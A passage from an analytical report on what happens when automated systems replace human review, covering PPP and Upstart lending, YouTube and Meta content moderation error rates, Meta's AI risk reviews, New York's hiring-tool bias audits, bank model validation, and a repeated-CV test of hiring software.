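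Supervision seems to have mattered as well. Celtic and Cross River, both regulated banks, worked with Bluevine, but the Select Subcommittee found that Celtic supervised it more closely. In the revised data the subcommittee used, about 10% of Celtic's loans had a warning sign, compared with nearly 20% of Cross River's. Cross River also worked with other fintechs, so its supervision of Bluevine can explain only part of the difference.

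The guarantee made careless lending profitable, though not inevitable, and automation made it possible on a much larger scale. Capital Plus reported 28 employees in April 2020 and went on to make 380,377 PPP loans, with Blueacorn's software and contractors doing much of the work. With so few employees, Capital Plus could not have read that many applications itself, and the guarantee would have been worth far less to it without outside help.

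Lenders can process loans faster without weakening their checks. Fuster and colleagues (2019), cited by Griffin and colleagues, found that online mortgage lenders processed loans faster than traditional banks and had fewer defaults. Defaults are only indirect evidence of verification, but widespread false applications would probably have raised them.

### What Upstart means by "fully automated"

Upstart lends without the PPP's guarantee, so someone other than the taxpayer loses money if Upstart accepts false information. Its automation rate, the share of its loans that required no human involvement by the company, is now over 90% (Upstart, 2026).

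The definition covers different stages for different products. For personal loans, including small ones, it runs from the first request for an interest rate to funding, so it includes any income and identity checks. For car loans and home equity credit lines, it stops at approval, because some local rules and outside organisations require a person to act before funding. A car loan can therefore count as fully automated even if an employee checks documents after approval.

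The phrase "by the company" also limits the definition, because it excludes work by a partner bank's staff. The banks set eligibility rules and interest rate caps, but they set them in advance for whole groups of applicants, so these decisions are not human review of any individual application.

The percentage also counts only completed loans. If a lender's software approves 91 loans without help and sends 30 doubtful applications to employees, who approve 9 and reject 21, the lender has made 100 loans. Of these, 91% were fully automated, but people reviewed about a quarter of the 121 applications. The automation rate would rise to 100% if the employees rejected all 30 without looking, or if the software approved all 30 unchecked. A higher rate could therefore reflect more wrongful refusals, more wrongful approvals or better software.

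Upstart made 115% more loans in 2025 than in 2024, while its headcount grew by 18%. This suggests that each loan took much less labour, but the figures don't measure how many false applications got through.

Upstart, like the PPP's fintechs, gets most of its revenue from fees. But private investors and partner banks fund most of its loans and can withdraw if they lose money. Upstart also risks some of its own money, with about $1.1 billion of loans on its balance sheet in June 2026. Both give it a stronger reason to verify than Kabbage had during the PPP.

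The returns on Upstart's loans are a poor guide to how well it verifies borrowers' information. Its *Form 10-Q/A* (2026) forecasts that its larger personal loans from five quarters in 2023 and 2024 will earn less than their targets. The cause could be false information that its checks missed, but it could also be a model that misjudged honest borrowers or an unexpected change in the economy. Re-verifying a random sample of those loans, including repaid ones, would help distinguish these causes.

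## What happened to moderation errors when platforms replaced reviewers

Re-checking a random sample of past decisions would reveal a good deal about Upstart's verification. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, already re-checks samples of the posts it removes and publishes the results. These results cover a period in which Meta first cut back its automated scanning and then began replacing human reviewers with AI. An earlier and more abrupt test came in March 2020, when moderators went home because of the pandemic.

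### YouTube in the pandemic

Before the pandemic, YouTube's software flagged videos that might break the rules and human reviewers assessed them. Every quarter the reviewers cleared millions of videos that the software had flagged, according to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). In March 2020 YouTube announced that software would start removing some videos without human review, and warned creators that it might remove permitted videos too.

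YouTube let its software remove more videos than its remaining reviewers could check, knowing that some permitted videos would also be removed. Limiting removals to what reviewers could check would have kept its decisions accurate but left more violating videos up. For violent extremism and child safety, YouTube deliberately accepted lower accuracy, and removals in those areas more than tripled.

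The counts below come from YouTube's enforcement reports, as given by Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* (2020) and MyJoyOnline (2020). The percentages are calculated from these counts.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | about 41,000 | about 161,000 |
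| Appeals as a share of removals | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Reinstatements as a share of appeals | 25% | 49% |
| Reinstatements as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

Removals nearly doubled, but reinstatements almost quadrupled. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, a senior reviewer who did not make the original decision reviews each appeal, so a reinstatement is fairly good evidence of a mistake. Creators have 30 days to appeal, so some of the second quarter's reinstatements were of videos removed in March. This makes the comparison less precise but could hardly explain a nearly fourfold rise.

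The 161,000 reinstatements are a minimum count of wrongful removals. Creators appealed fewer than 3% of removals, and they had less reason to appeal because YouTube mostly withheld its normal penalty, a "strike" against the channel, when no person had reviewed the video. If all removals were wrong as often as the appealed ones, YouTube wrongly removed about 5.6 million videos in the second quarter, compared with 1.5 million in the first. Both estimates are almost certainly too high, since people whose videos plainly broke the rules had little to gain from appealing.

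YouTube lost reviewers and lowered its threshold for removal at the same time, so this evidence doesn't prove that software judges videos worse than people do. A lower threshold produces more wrongful removals whether software or people apply it. But the two changes were connected, because reviewers had allowed YouTube to flag videos widely and still remove them accurately. Without enough reviewers, it had to either remove more videos wrongly or leave up more that broke its rules.

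YouTube reduced human review to protect its staff, not to save money, and it put extra resources into appeals, so some review took place after removal instead of before it. By September 2020 it was bringing more reviewers back. Tubefilter's *YouTube Bringing More Human Mods Back To Work After Coronavirus-Related Pause* reports that YouTube executive Neal Mohan thinks people make more nuanced decisions, especially about hate speech, medical misinformation and harassment. In a later quarter, according to Google's figures, YouTube removed 9.1 million videos and reinstated 46,372, or 0.5%. That is lower than even the early 2020 share, but the software had also changed by then.

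### Facebook in the same months

Facebook also sent its reviewers home in March 2020, with more mixed results. Rosen (2020) wrote in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* that the company relied heavily on people to review posts about suicide, self-injury and child exploitation, and that it had acted on fewer of these posts with fewer reviewers. Removals rose where Facebook relied on software. It acted on 9.6 million hate speech posts in the first quarter and 22.5 million in the second, after extending automated detection in languages such as Spanish, Arabic and Burmese.

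The missing reviewers do not account for all of the fall in the number of suicide and self-injury posts that Facebook acted on. The number was 5 million in the last quarter of 2019. Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020) reports 1.7 million for the first quarter of 2020 and 911,000 for the second. Most of the fall therefore came in the first quarter, when reviewers were at work until March. Facebook also later found that it had recorded some of these posts in 2020 as violent content, according to Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* (2024).

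Outsiders cannot tell how many of the 22.5 million hate speech decisions were mistakes, because the checks that would have revealed them also needed people. Facebook could not always offer an appeal, so the sharp fall in the number of appeals does not show that it made fewer mistakes. Users could still say they disagreed with a decision, but until 2022 the company left these objections out of its appeal figures. It also did not calculate how often users saw nudity or graphic violence that quarter, because it prioritized removing harmful posts over measuring them.

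### Meta cuts back its automated scanning

By the end of 2024, Meta had decided that it was removing too much content. Its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimated that one or two in every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, excluding action against large spam attacks. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would focus automated scanning on illegal content and serious violations, and rely more on users to report the rest. It also dropped restrictions on subjects such as immigration and gender, according to Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*.

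Meta audited its automated systems and switched off those that made too many mistakes. It raised the confidence threshold the others had to meet before removing a post, and in some cases added further layers of review.

Meta said it had halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025. Its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the weekly reduction at more than 75%. By the third quarter, weekly mistakes had fallen by more than 90% worldwide, according to Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes*. These reductions came before the announcement that AI would replace many of the reviewers, so they are poor evidence that AI does the reviewers' job better.

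### How Meta measures its errors

Precision is the share of removed posts that Meta was right to remove. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), the company samples posts it has acted on, and people label each one as violating the rules or not. Two people may label the same post, with a third to break a tie. If 900 of 1,000 sampled removals turn out to be violations, estimated precision is 90%, with a margin of error that depends on the sample. The measure covers most, but not yet all, of Meta's enforcement on Facebook and Instagram.

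Prevalence covers the opposite mistake, which is failing to remove content that breaks the rules. Meta samples views of content, and labellers judge whether the content viewed breaks the rules. If 20 of 10,000 sampled views were of prohibited violence, prevalence is 0.2%. A violating post that a million people see affects the figure far more than one that ten people see. Prevalence therefore measures how much violating content users are exposed to, and is a poor measure of how many violating posts the platform missed.

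Both measures depend on the labellers. Meta said in its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) that better training for its labellers had raised the measured prevalence of violent content on Facebook. A year later, it attributed an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram entirely to better measurement.

Meta's prevalence figures also depend on the rules in force. If Meta permits an insult it used to prohibit, posts containing the insult no longer count toward prevalence, though users see just as many of them. Because Meta changed its rules in January 2025, its figures from before and after that month do not measure quite the same thing.

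Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls Over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022) includes a report by Ernst & Young, an outside accounting firm that examined the enforcement metrics for the last quarter of 2021. Meta published its first global precision figures about four years later.

### Fewer removals, fewer mistakes

The number of wrongful removals follows from precision and the number of removals:

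mistakes = removals × (1 − precision)

Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) describes the same calculation, which the company makes separately for each type of violation before adding up the results. The table shows the formula applied to an imaginary platform.

| | Removals | Precision | Mistakes | Fall in mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 million | 80% | 20 million | |
| Half the removals | 50 million | 80% | 10 million | 50% |
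| Half the removals, better precision | 50 million | 90% | 5 million | 75% |
| A tenth of the removals | 10 million | 80% | 2 million | 90% |
| Same removals, far better precision | 100 million | 98% | 2 million | 90% |

A platform can therefore cut its mistaken removals by 90% by removing a tenth as many posts, even if its judgment doesn't improve. To get the same reduction while removing as many posts as before, a platform with 80% precision would have to raise it to 98%.

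Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, far below 98%. The estimate for December 2024, of one or two mistakes in every ten removals, implies precision of 80% to 90%, so the error rate had roughly halved at best. For the number of mistakes to fall by 90%, removals would also have had to fall by about 80% or more.

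That calculation is rough, because the December estimate left out action against large spam attacks and the later figures may include it. Some of the falls in removals that Meta has published are also smaller. Facebook's spam removals halved from 730 million in the last quarter of 2024 to 366 million in the next, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Removals for hateful content dropped to 3.4 million, the lowest figure since 2018. The published numbers can't reproduce the 90% exactly, but they leave little doubt that removing less accounts for much of it. SMEX, a digital rights group, made this argument about the first results, and Social Media Today made it about the third quarter's.

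Removing less can still be an improvement if most of the removals Meta gave up were mistakes, but that also depends on how much more violating content users then saw. Meta reported little change for most types of violation. The main exception was violent and graphic content on Facebook, shown in these figures from Meta's successive reports.

| Period | Share of views | Meta's explanation for the change |
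|---|---|---|
| October–December 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| January–March 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and the effort to reduce mistakes |
| July–September 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Mainly changes in how reviewers label samples |
| October–December 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
| April–June 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Measured prevalence roughly tripled in 18 months. Meta's summary gave no figure for the second quarter of 2025, but said that prevalence had risen because of its changes to reduce mistakes. At least some of the increase was therefore a side effect of reducing wrongful removals. It is unclear how much of it was, because the labelling changed partway through the series.

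Meta also said that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. A platform that removed one post in 2,000 would meet that threshold even if every removal was a mistake, so the number of wrongful removals is more informative. Nightingale reports more than 36.5 million on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, or more than 570,000 a day across the two platforms.

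### Language models take over from reviewers

Meta was already using large language models to reduce its reviewers' workload before it announced that the models would replace people. By May 2025, the models were taking posts out of the review queue when they classified them with high confidence as breaking no rules. If a model misclassifies one of these posts, the post stays up and no reviewer sees it. Such a mistake may affect prevalence but can't affect precision.

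In March 2026 Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy more advanced AI across its apps over the next few years and reduce its "reliance on third-party vendors", as quoted by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. The vendors are companies such as Accenture, whose employees had been reviewing posts by hand, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

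In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta promised to move to AI only where it had consistently done better than the existing system in tests. The company said people would still write the rules, evaluate the models and make the highest-stakes decisions. In its early results, one system caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as people did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Another stopped 5,000 attempts a day to trick users out of their login details. No review team had been catching these attempts, so the second result involves no loss of human review.

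By June, language models at Meta were handling half of the cases that would otherwise have gone to a human reviewer, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which summarises a report in the *Financial Times*. Meta expected the models to handle nine in ten of these cases for some types of content by the end of the year. These cases do not include the many posts that older software was already removing on its own.

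The newspaper's sources said the main purpose was to help pay for Meta's investment in AI, which Meta denied. Meta had begun automating risk reviews of new features a year earlier, and some employees thought it was moving too fast and lacked adequate measures of performance. They said the models had blocked or hidden harmless posts. Meta rejected this criticism too.

In November 2026 employees told the *Guardian* that layoffs had left them with "skeleton teams". According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, some teams had two-thirds or even half of their former staff. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) instead describes cuts of half or two-thirds, which would leave the worst-hit teams with only a third. Both summaries report staff saying that the AI missed nuance, especially outside English,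 and removed legitimate posts. One employee told the newspaper that it had become much harder for users to reach anyone who could help.

Meta replied that in its latest tests the AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations. Suppose that human reviewers remove 1,000 posts, 900 of them rightly and 100 wrongly. If "mistakes" means wrongful removals, AI given the same material would remove 990 rightly and 87 wrongly, which would raise precision from 90% to about 92%. Moving a threshold would not normally produce both gains. If the result holds outside the tests, it is a real improvement and counts against the displacement claim.

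The staff accounts and the test results can both be true. Meta's figures are averages, and a system can beat people on average while doing worse on satire or in Burmese. The employees described the cases that reached them, which were probably the hard ones, and they could not count the mistakes that AI avoided. Some may also have been defending their colleagues' jobs, and Meta was defending its own decision.

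Correcting fewer mistakes afterward could also cancel out a 13% improvement. If reviewers used to correct 30 of every 100 mistakes but now correct only 17 of 87, 70 remain either way. The employees' complaint that users could no longer get help therefore matters, and a test of the AI's first decisions does not address it.

### Precision after the change

Meta's published precision has not fallen since AI began taking over from reviewers. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), it averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026.

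| | Third quarter of 2025 | End of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | more than 90% | around 91% |
| Instagram | more than 87% | around 92% |

These figures are the best public evidence in Meta's favour. Language models were by then handling half of the review requests, so if replacing reviewers had caused a general collapse in accuracy, it should have been at least partly visible in the figures. But they cover removals by every method, so better decisions elsewhere could have masked worse ones in the cases that AI took over from people. They also stop five months before the employees spoke to the *Guardian*.

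Higher precision doesn't guarantee fewer mistakes either, because the number of removals can also rise. On Instagram, wrongful removals fell from about 13 in every 100 removals to about 8, so their total would have risen only if removals had grown by more than about 60%. Facebook's improvement was much smaller, and an 11% rise in removals would have cancelled it. Meta says its new systems find 10% more violations. If Facebook removed 10% more violating posts at a precision of 91% instead of 90%, wrongful removals would fall by only about 2%.

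A quarterly average can also hide a short failure. Meta disclosed in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that a bug had more than doubled wrongful removals for "a very brief period" in late 2025, but did not say how long it lasted. If mistakes exactly doubled for one week in a 13-week quarter, precision over the quarter would fall only from 90% to about 89.3%. At the previous quarter's rate, though, that week would have added about four million wrongful removals. Human reviewers also make mistakes, but they are unlikely to all start making twice as many at the same time.

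### What a global average hides

Spam makes up most of the moderation totals. Meta notes that Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam a quarter but fewer than 10 million posts for violence and incitement, and that it would be wrong to apply the precision of one category to the other. If Facebook removed 300 million pieces of spam with 92% precision and 8 million posts for incitement with 50% precision, its overall precision would be about 91%, even though half of the incitement removals were mistakes.

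A single global figure can also hide differences between languages. Meta labels samples in several languages and is confident that they represent the whole, but a representative sample will contain few posts from a small language. The new AI covers languages spoken by 98% of people online, according to Meta, whereas the older systems covered about 80 languages. Even mediocre AI might improve moderation in a language that had no coverage before, but it might make moderation worse in one that had a good team of human reviewers.

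Precision also counts posts rather than accounts and gives every mistake the same weight, although a wrongful ban can take away someone's livelihood and many wrongful removals do little harm. *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (Constantin, 2026) draws on *New York Times* reporting about people who lost their accounts. Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers until Meta flagged their accounts for deletion in March 2026 for alleged fraud. Athenia Rodney, who runs a group called JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken them over. Meta restored them only after the newspaper intervened.

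Meta replied that its older tools, not its new AI, had banned all five accounts that the newspaper raised. The older tools were automated too, and the owners' main difficulty was getting anyone to correct the decisions. Hanson appealed, and a week later Meta refused and told her she could not request another review. Constantin describes the appeal as automated. Meta had said that people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, so either a person reviewed Hanson's case or the promise did not apply to it. More than 60,000 users have signed a petition asking for human review of appeals.

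*Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* reports that Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month. The increase may partly reflect more people knowing about the group, and the count does not show which takedowns were wrong. Meta has said that its Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews its moderation decisions, will examine how it disables accounts, which may provide better evidence.

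Precision also doesn't measure what happens after a removal. Of two platforms with 90% precision, one might restore most wrongly removed posts within a day and the other almost none. In early 2025 Meta reported that appeals and restored posts had fallen along with removals. That could be because Meta made fewer mistakes or because users had given up on the appeal process.

### When AI also does the measuring

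In March 2026 Meta said that it was starting to use AI to help measure prevalence, and that its next reports would reflect this. In the next set of figures, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta credits language models with closing gaps in its enforcement. That may well be right, but the comparison is less reliable because the measurement method was changing over the same period.

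The greater risk is that the AI that measures prevalence will miss the same kinds of violations as the AI that removes posts. Suppose that 10,000 sampled views include 30 of violating posts, and that 20 of the 30 are of posts with slang that the enforcement model can't interpret. Human labellers who know the slang find all 30, so measured prevalence is 0.3%. A labelling model with the same weakness finds only 10, so measured prevalence is 0.1%. Prevalence is especially vulnerable to this error because violating posts that are still up are disproportionately the ones that the enforcement model missed.

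The same thing could happen to precision. If a model takes a joke literally and removes it, a similar model would probably mark the removal as correct. Meta has announced AI assistance only for measuring prevalence, and in its December 2025 description of precision, people still label the samples.

AI could also improve the measurements. It could label far larger samples in more languages, and its labels need not shift whenever a group of reviewers receives new training, as Meta's figures repeatedly have. Human labellers also have blind spots, and an employee labelling posts in a second language may miss the same slang as the model.

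Whether the labels improve depends partly on people continuing to check them. Meta trained its moderation models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals, according to heise online, and YouTube said in 2020 that human review was necessary to train and correct its systems. Agarwal and colleagues at Meta described human effort as moving from deciding cases to measuring errors. If AI takes over much of the measuring too, Meta will have fewer new human decisions to help it find errors that both the moderation model and the model checking it have made.

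## Audits, ethical review and second opinions on the system itself

An organisation that stops reading individual cases can still test the system that decides them. Correcting one faulty scoring rule can help thousands of applicants, far more than a recruiter could help by rereading applications one at a time. Such tests could make up for some of the lost review if someone runs them and checks for the right errors.

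Audits, ethical review and second opinions on a system can't fully make up for the loss of quality checks and human review in individual decisions. An audit might find that a tool wrongly rejects 5% of good applicants, but none of those applicants would learn that they had been wrongly rejected. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) similarly distinguishes appeals and explanations, which protect people in individual decisions, from bias audits, which mostly apply while a system is in development.

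### Meta's reviews of new features

Ethical review can come earlier than any other check and stop a product before anyone uses it. For years, teams at Meta considered whether each new feature might violate users' privacy, harm children or spread misleading or toxic content. In May 2025, NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* reported, citing internal documents, that the company would soon automate up to 90% of these risk assessments.

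Risk assessors previously had to approve a feature before it could go out to billions of users. Now the product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team then confirms for itself that it has met the requirements. People still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but no longer by default, and the product team decides whether to ask for a review.

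Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues", and audited the automated decisions. The documents NPR saw showed that it was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety, risks to young people and violent content. Both could be true, since a change in a sensitive area can be minor, but then whether a change gets human review depends heavily on who decides what is minor.

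The AI also depends on what the product team writes in the questionnaire. Suppose a team doesn't realise that its new contact-suggestion feature will suggest children to adult strangers. If the team answers "no" to a question about risks to minors, nothing in its answers would prompt the AI to require a safeguard. A sceptical reviewer might have asked how the feature picks its suggestions. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that some past self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises". Meta also judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch, which discourages them from asking for a human review.

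Meta's plan fits the first two parts of the displacement claim unusually well. People had done almost all of these reviews, and Meta wanted to release products faster. The third part, that errors rose, has much less support. The employees who spoke to NPR were predicting harm while the new process was still rolling out, and they had no count of harmful launches before or after the change. One former employee said that outside scrutiny of Meta's new products regularly found problems the company should have taken more seriously. The former employee meant this as an argument against speeding up, but it also suggests that the human reviews had let many problems through.

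### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated hiring and promotion tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for race and sex bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Candidates may ask for a human review instead, but *Null Compliance* (2024) points out that the employer doesn't have to provide one unless another law requires it.

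The audit's main figure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.8 (40% divided by 50%). American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though it might face a claim under other discrimination laws.

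For tools that give scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scored above the median. This can miss a gap between groups at the employer's actual cut-off. If 1,000 people apply and the employer interviews the top 20, men and women could be equally likely to score in the top 500 even if all 20 interviews went to men.

Few employers have published an audit. For *Null Compliance*, 155 students checked 391 employers in the law's first months and found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. A later search for *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) took hundreds of hours and found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500.

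The other 373 employers in the first study did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools, and the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those made by people. Two employers can therefore have different legal duties even if they use the same software. Each employer also decides for itself whether the law applies, and outsiders don't have enough information to challenge that decision.

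This rule lets an employer avoid an audit by claiming human review, even if the review is nominal. In New York, the British employers who told the ICO that a person made their decisions, when software probably did, might have concluded in good faith that they needed no audit. Their applicants would then have had neither a real human review nor an audited tool.

Employers also have a financial reason not to publish their audits. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, while a published disparity could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case. *Null Compliance* suggests that employers' discretion may explain why nearly all the ratios it found were above 0.8. If employers with bad results keep them private, the published audits will make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

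In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, 75% of them never reached the department. A low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that applicants had no grounds to complain.

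The department reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. Nobody has proved 17 violations, but such a large gap suggests that the department's checks were superficial. The department could have asked the city's technology office for help, under an arrangement that the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) describes, but DLA Piper reports that it did not. The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

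### What an impact ratio leaves out

Better enforcement would produce more audits, but an impact ratio compares groups' selection rates and doesn't measure whether the tool selects the right people. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 40 of each would do it well. One tool selects all 40 suitable men, 10 unsuitable men and 38 suitable women, while a second selects by coin toss. The first tool has an impact ratio of 0.76, and 78 of the 88 people it selects are suitable. The coin toss would have a ratio close to 1, but only about 40% of the people it selected would be suitable.

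| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women | Suitable applicants rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate tool | 50 | 38 | 0.76 | 2 |
| Coin toss | about 50 | about 50 | about 1 | about 40 |

The accurate tool's ratio falls below four-fifths, while the coin toss has a nearly perfect ratio even though it rejects half of the suitable applicants. The lower ratio would still be worth investigating, because the tool treats unsuitable men more favourably than suitable women. But an employer that replaced its recruiters with the coin toss could still report excellent results in its bias audit.

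The law allows auditors to use invented "test data" when there are too few real applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found audits that had used a random number generator to produce the applicants' scores, so the ratios in those audits don't measure how the tool treats real people. Only 16% of the audit reports used test data, though.

Missing information was a more common problem. In 83% of the 116 audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the auditors had left those people out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how low each ratio could go if everyone with missing information belonged to the group in question and the tool had rejected them all. On that assumption, which they acknowledge is extreme, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the excluded applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the rest, the figure fell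 to 28%.

Auditors may also pool data from several employers, which can hide differences between jobs. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, whose software screened applicants for 156 employers. Across all jobs, the software recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.9. When the researchers looked at each position separately, about 11% of positions had a statistically significant ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants. These positions received about 26% of all applications from Black applicants.

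Those figures cover only the roughly 40% of applicants who stated their race. A low ratio can justify an investigation, but it doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. Still, the figures show how little a pooled audit can reveal. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Smith (2026), in *Q&A*, that the company's own published audits had found no measurable bias, and that buyers tend to take an audit "at face value". If so, a reassuring audit might discourage an employer from checking its own results.

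Narayanan argues that the focus on bias has let vendors avoid the more basic question of whether their tools work. Writing in 2025, he knew of no vendor that had allowed an independent audit of validity, meaning whether the scores predict something like job performance. He cites a test of Retorio, which analyses videos of applicants. The same video scored much higher after testers digitally added a bookshelf to the background. His criticism is strongest for video analysis and personality games. The online test that Hoffman and colleagues studied at 15 firms seemed to select people who stayed longer, so some hiring tools pass at least one validity test when researchers get the data.

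### How banks test their models

Lending has a stronger tradition of testing whether models work. The main American guidance for banks is now *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve and two other regulators issued on 17 April 2026. It describes three parts of validation. Validators examine the model's design, assumptions and data, usually before the bank first uses it. They compare its predictions with what later happened. They also keep monitoring it in case customers or the economy change.

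The guidance calls for "effective challenge" by experts who have the knowledge to criticise the model, enough independence to be objective, and the standing to get it changed. This is similar to the standard for human review of a single case, but it applies to the whole system.

Suppose a model predicts that 100 of 2,000 borrowers will default, and the bank's policy is to investigate if more than 120 do. If 160 default, the validators might have the bank recalibrate or replace the model. An underwriter who read files one at a time might never notice that defaults were higher than expected. But the bank can compare predicted and actual defaults only after borrowers have started to default, so in a sudden crisis like the pandemic, the comparison would come later than an underwriter's decision to lend less.

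Validation is also much better at catching wrongful acceptances than wrongful refusals. One reason is the selective labels problem, since the bank can't observe whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. The guidance also defines model risk in terms of "adverse financial consequences", and refusing someone who would have repaid costs the bank only a little lost profit, so a validator has less reason to look for these mistakes.

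Regulators have recently become less demanding. The Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance said validation should generally be done by staff who had not developed the model, did not use it and had no stake in the result. The 2026 guidance that replaces it still calls for independent challenge, but says the quality of validation depends on its rigour and not on how the bank organises its staff. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and a bank that ignores it will not face "supervisory criticism" for that alone. Regulators can still act if poor testing leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law.

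The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the regulators consider too new, and simple rule-based software. A rule that refuses everyone below a certain income might therefore get no validation under the guidance, though banks should still decide on suitable controls. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the accompanying bulletin from the OCC, which regulates national banks, also withdrew 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models. It said that the regulators planned to ask banks for information about their use of AI. In June, The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported that regulators were already questioning banks in private.

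This doesn't prove that banks now test their models less, since a bad model costs them money whatever the guidance says. But it is hard to argue that supervisors tightened checks on the models to make up for banks having fewer underwriters.

A bank that buys its model may also have trouble testing it, because the vendor may not share its code, data or method. The guidance still recommends validating bought models, including by comparing their results with real outcomes. Outsiders who want to test a hiring tool have even less information and usually can't see any outcomes.

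### The same CV, scored ten times

Auditors can test a system without outcome data by submitting the same application more than once. The campaign group Privacy International did this in January and February 2026 on two hiring platforms, Manatal and Talenteria. Its researchers created ten identical vacancies for a legal officer and ten for a technologist, and sent one copy of the same CV to each (*Humanless Resources*).

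Talenteria gave copies of the legal officer's CV scores from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10. An employer that rejected everyone below 6 would have rejected some copies and interviewed others. The technologist's CV scored between 1.9 and 3.3, so the same employer would have rejected every copy. Manatal was more consistent, giving eight of the ten copies of the technologist's CV a score of 28%. Talenteria's AI video interviewer also varied, scoring the same scripted answers for the legal officer job from 4.9 to 6.0.

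When the researchers set a rejection threshold of 6 on Talenteria, the software applied it inconsistently, rejecting two technologist applications that had scored 2.83 but not others with the same score. Both platforms also favored CVs written by ChatGPT, including one with a placeholder where the applicant's degree should have been, which a recruiter would have noticed within seconds of opening the CV.

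Privacy International's test was small and used free trials of just two products. Talenteria said it had since changed its AI model and scoring, and that recruiters could now override the scores. Manatal did not respond. Privacy International did not have human recruiters score the same CVs, and people can be inconsistent too. The results are good evidence that these scores were unreliable at the time, but not that recruiters would have done better.

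A bias audit could easily miss random scoring errors. If scores vary at random by the same amount for men and women, the impact ratio may stay close to 1 no matter how many good applicants get low scores by chance. Random errors are better for applicants than consistent ones in one way, because someone who scores 5.5 at one employer might score 7.23 at the next.

### Rejected by every employer

Pymetrics assessed job applicants with 12 or 16 short online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thinking. The company kept the results for 330 days and reused them if an applicant applied to a second employer in that time. It trained each model on how at least 50 of an employer's current staff had played, so the models usually differed, but 42 of them served more than one employer.

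Suppose three employers each reject 400 of the same 1,000 applicants. How many people all three reject depends on how similar their decisions are.

| How the employers decide | Total rejections | Applicants rejected by all three |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1,200 | about 64 |
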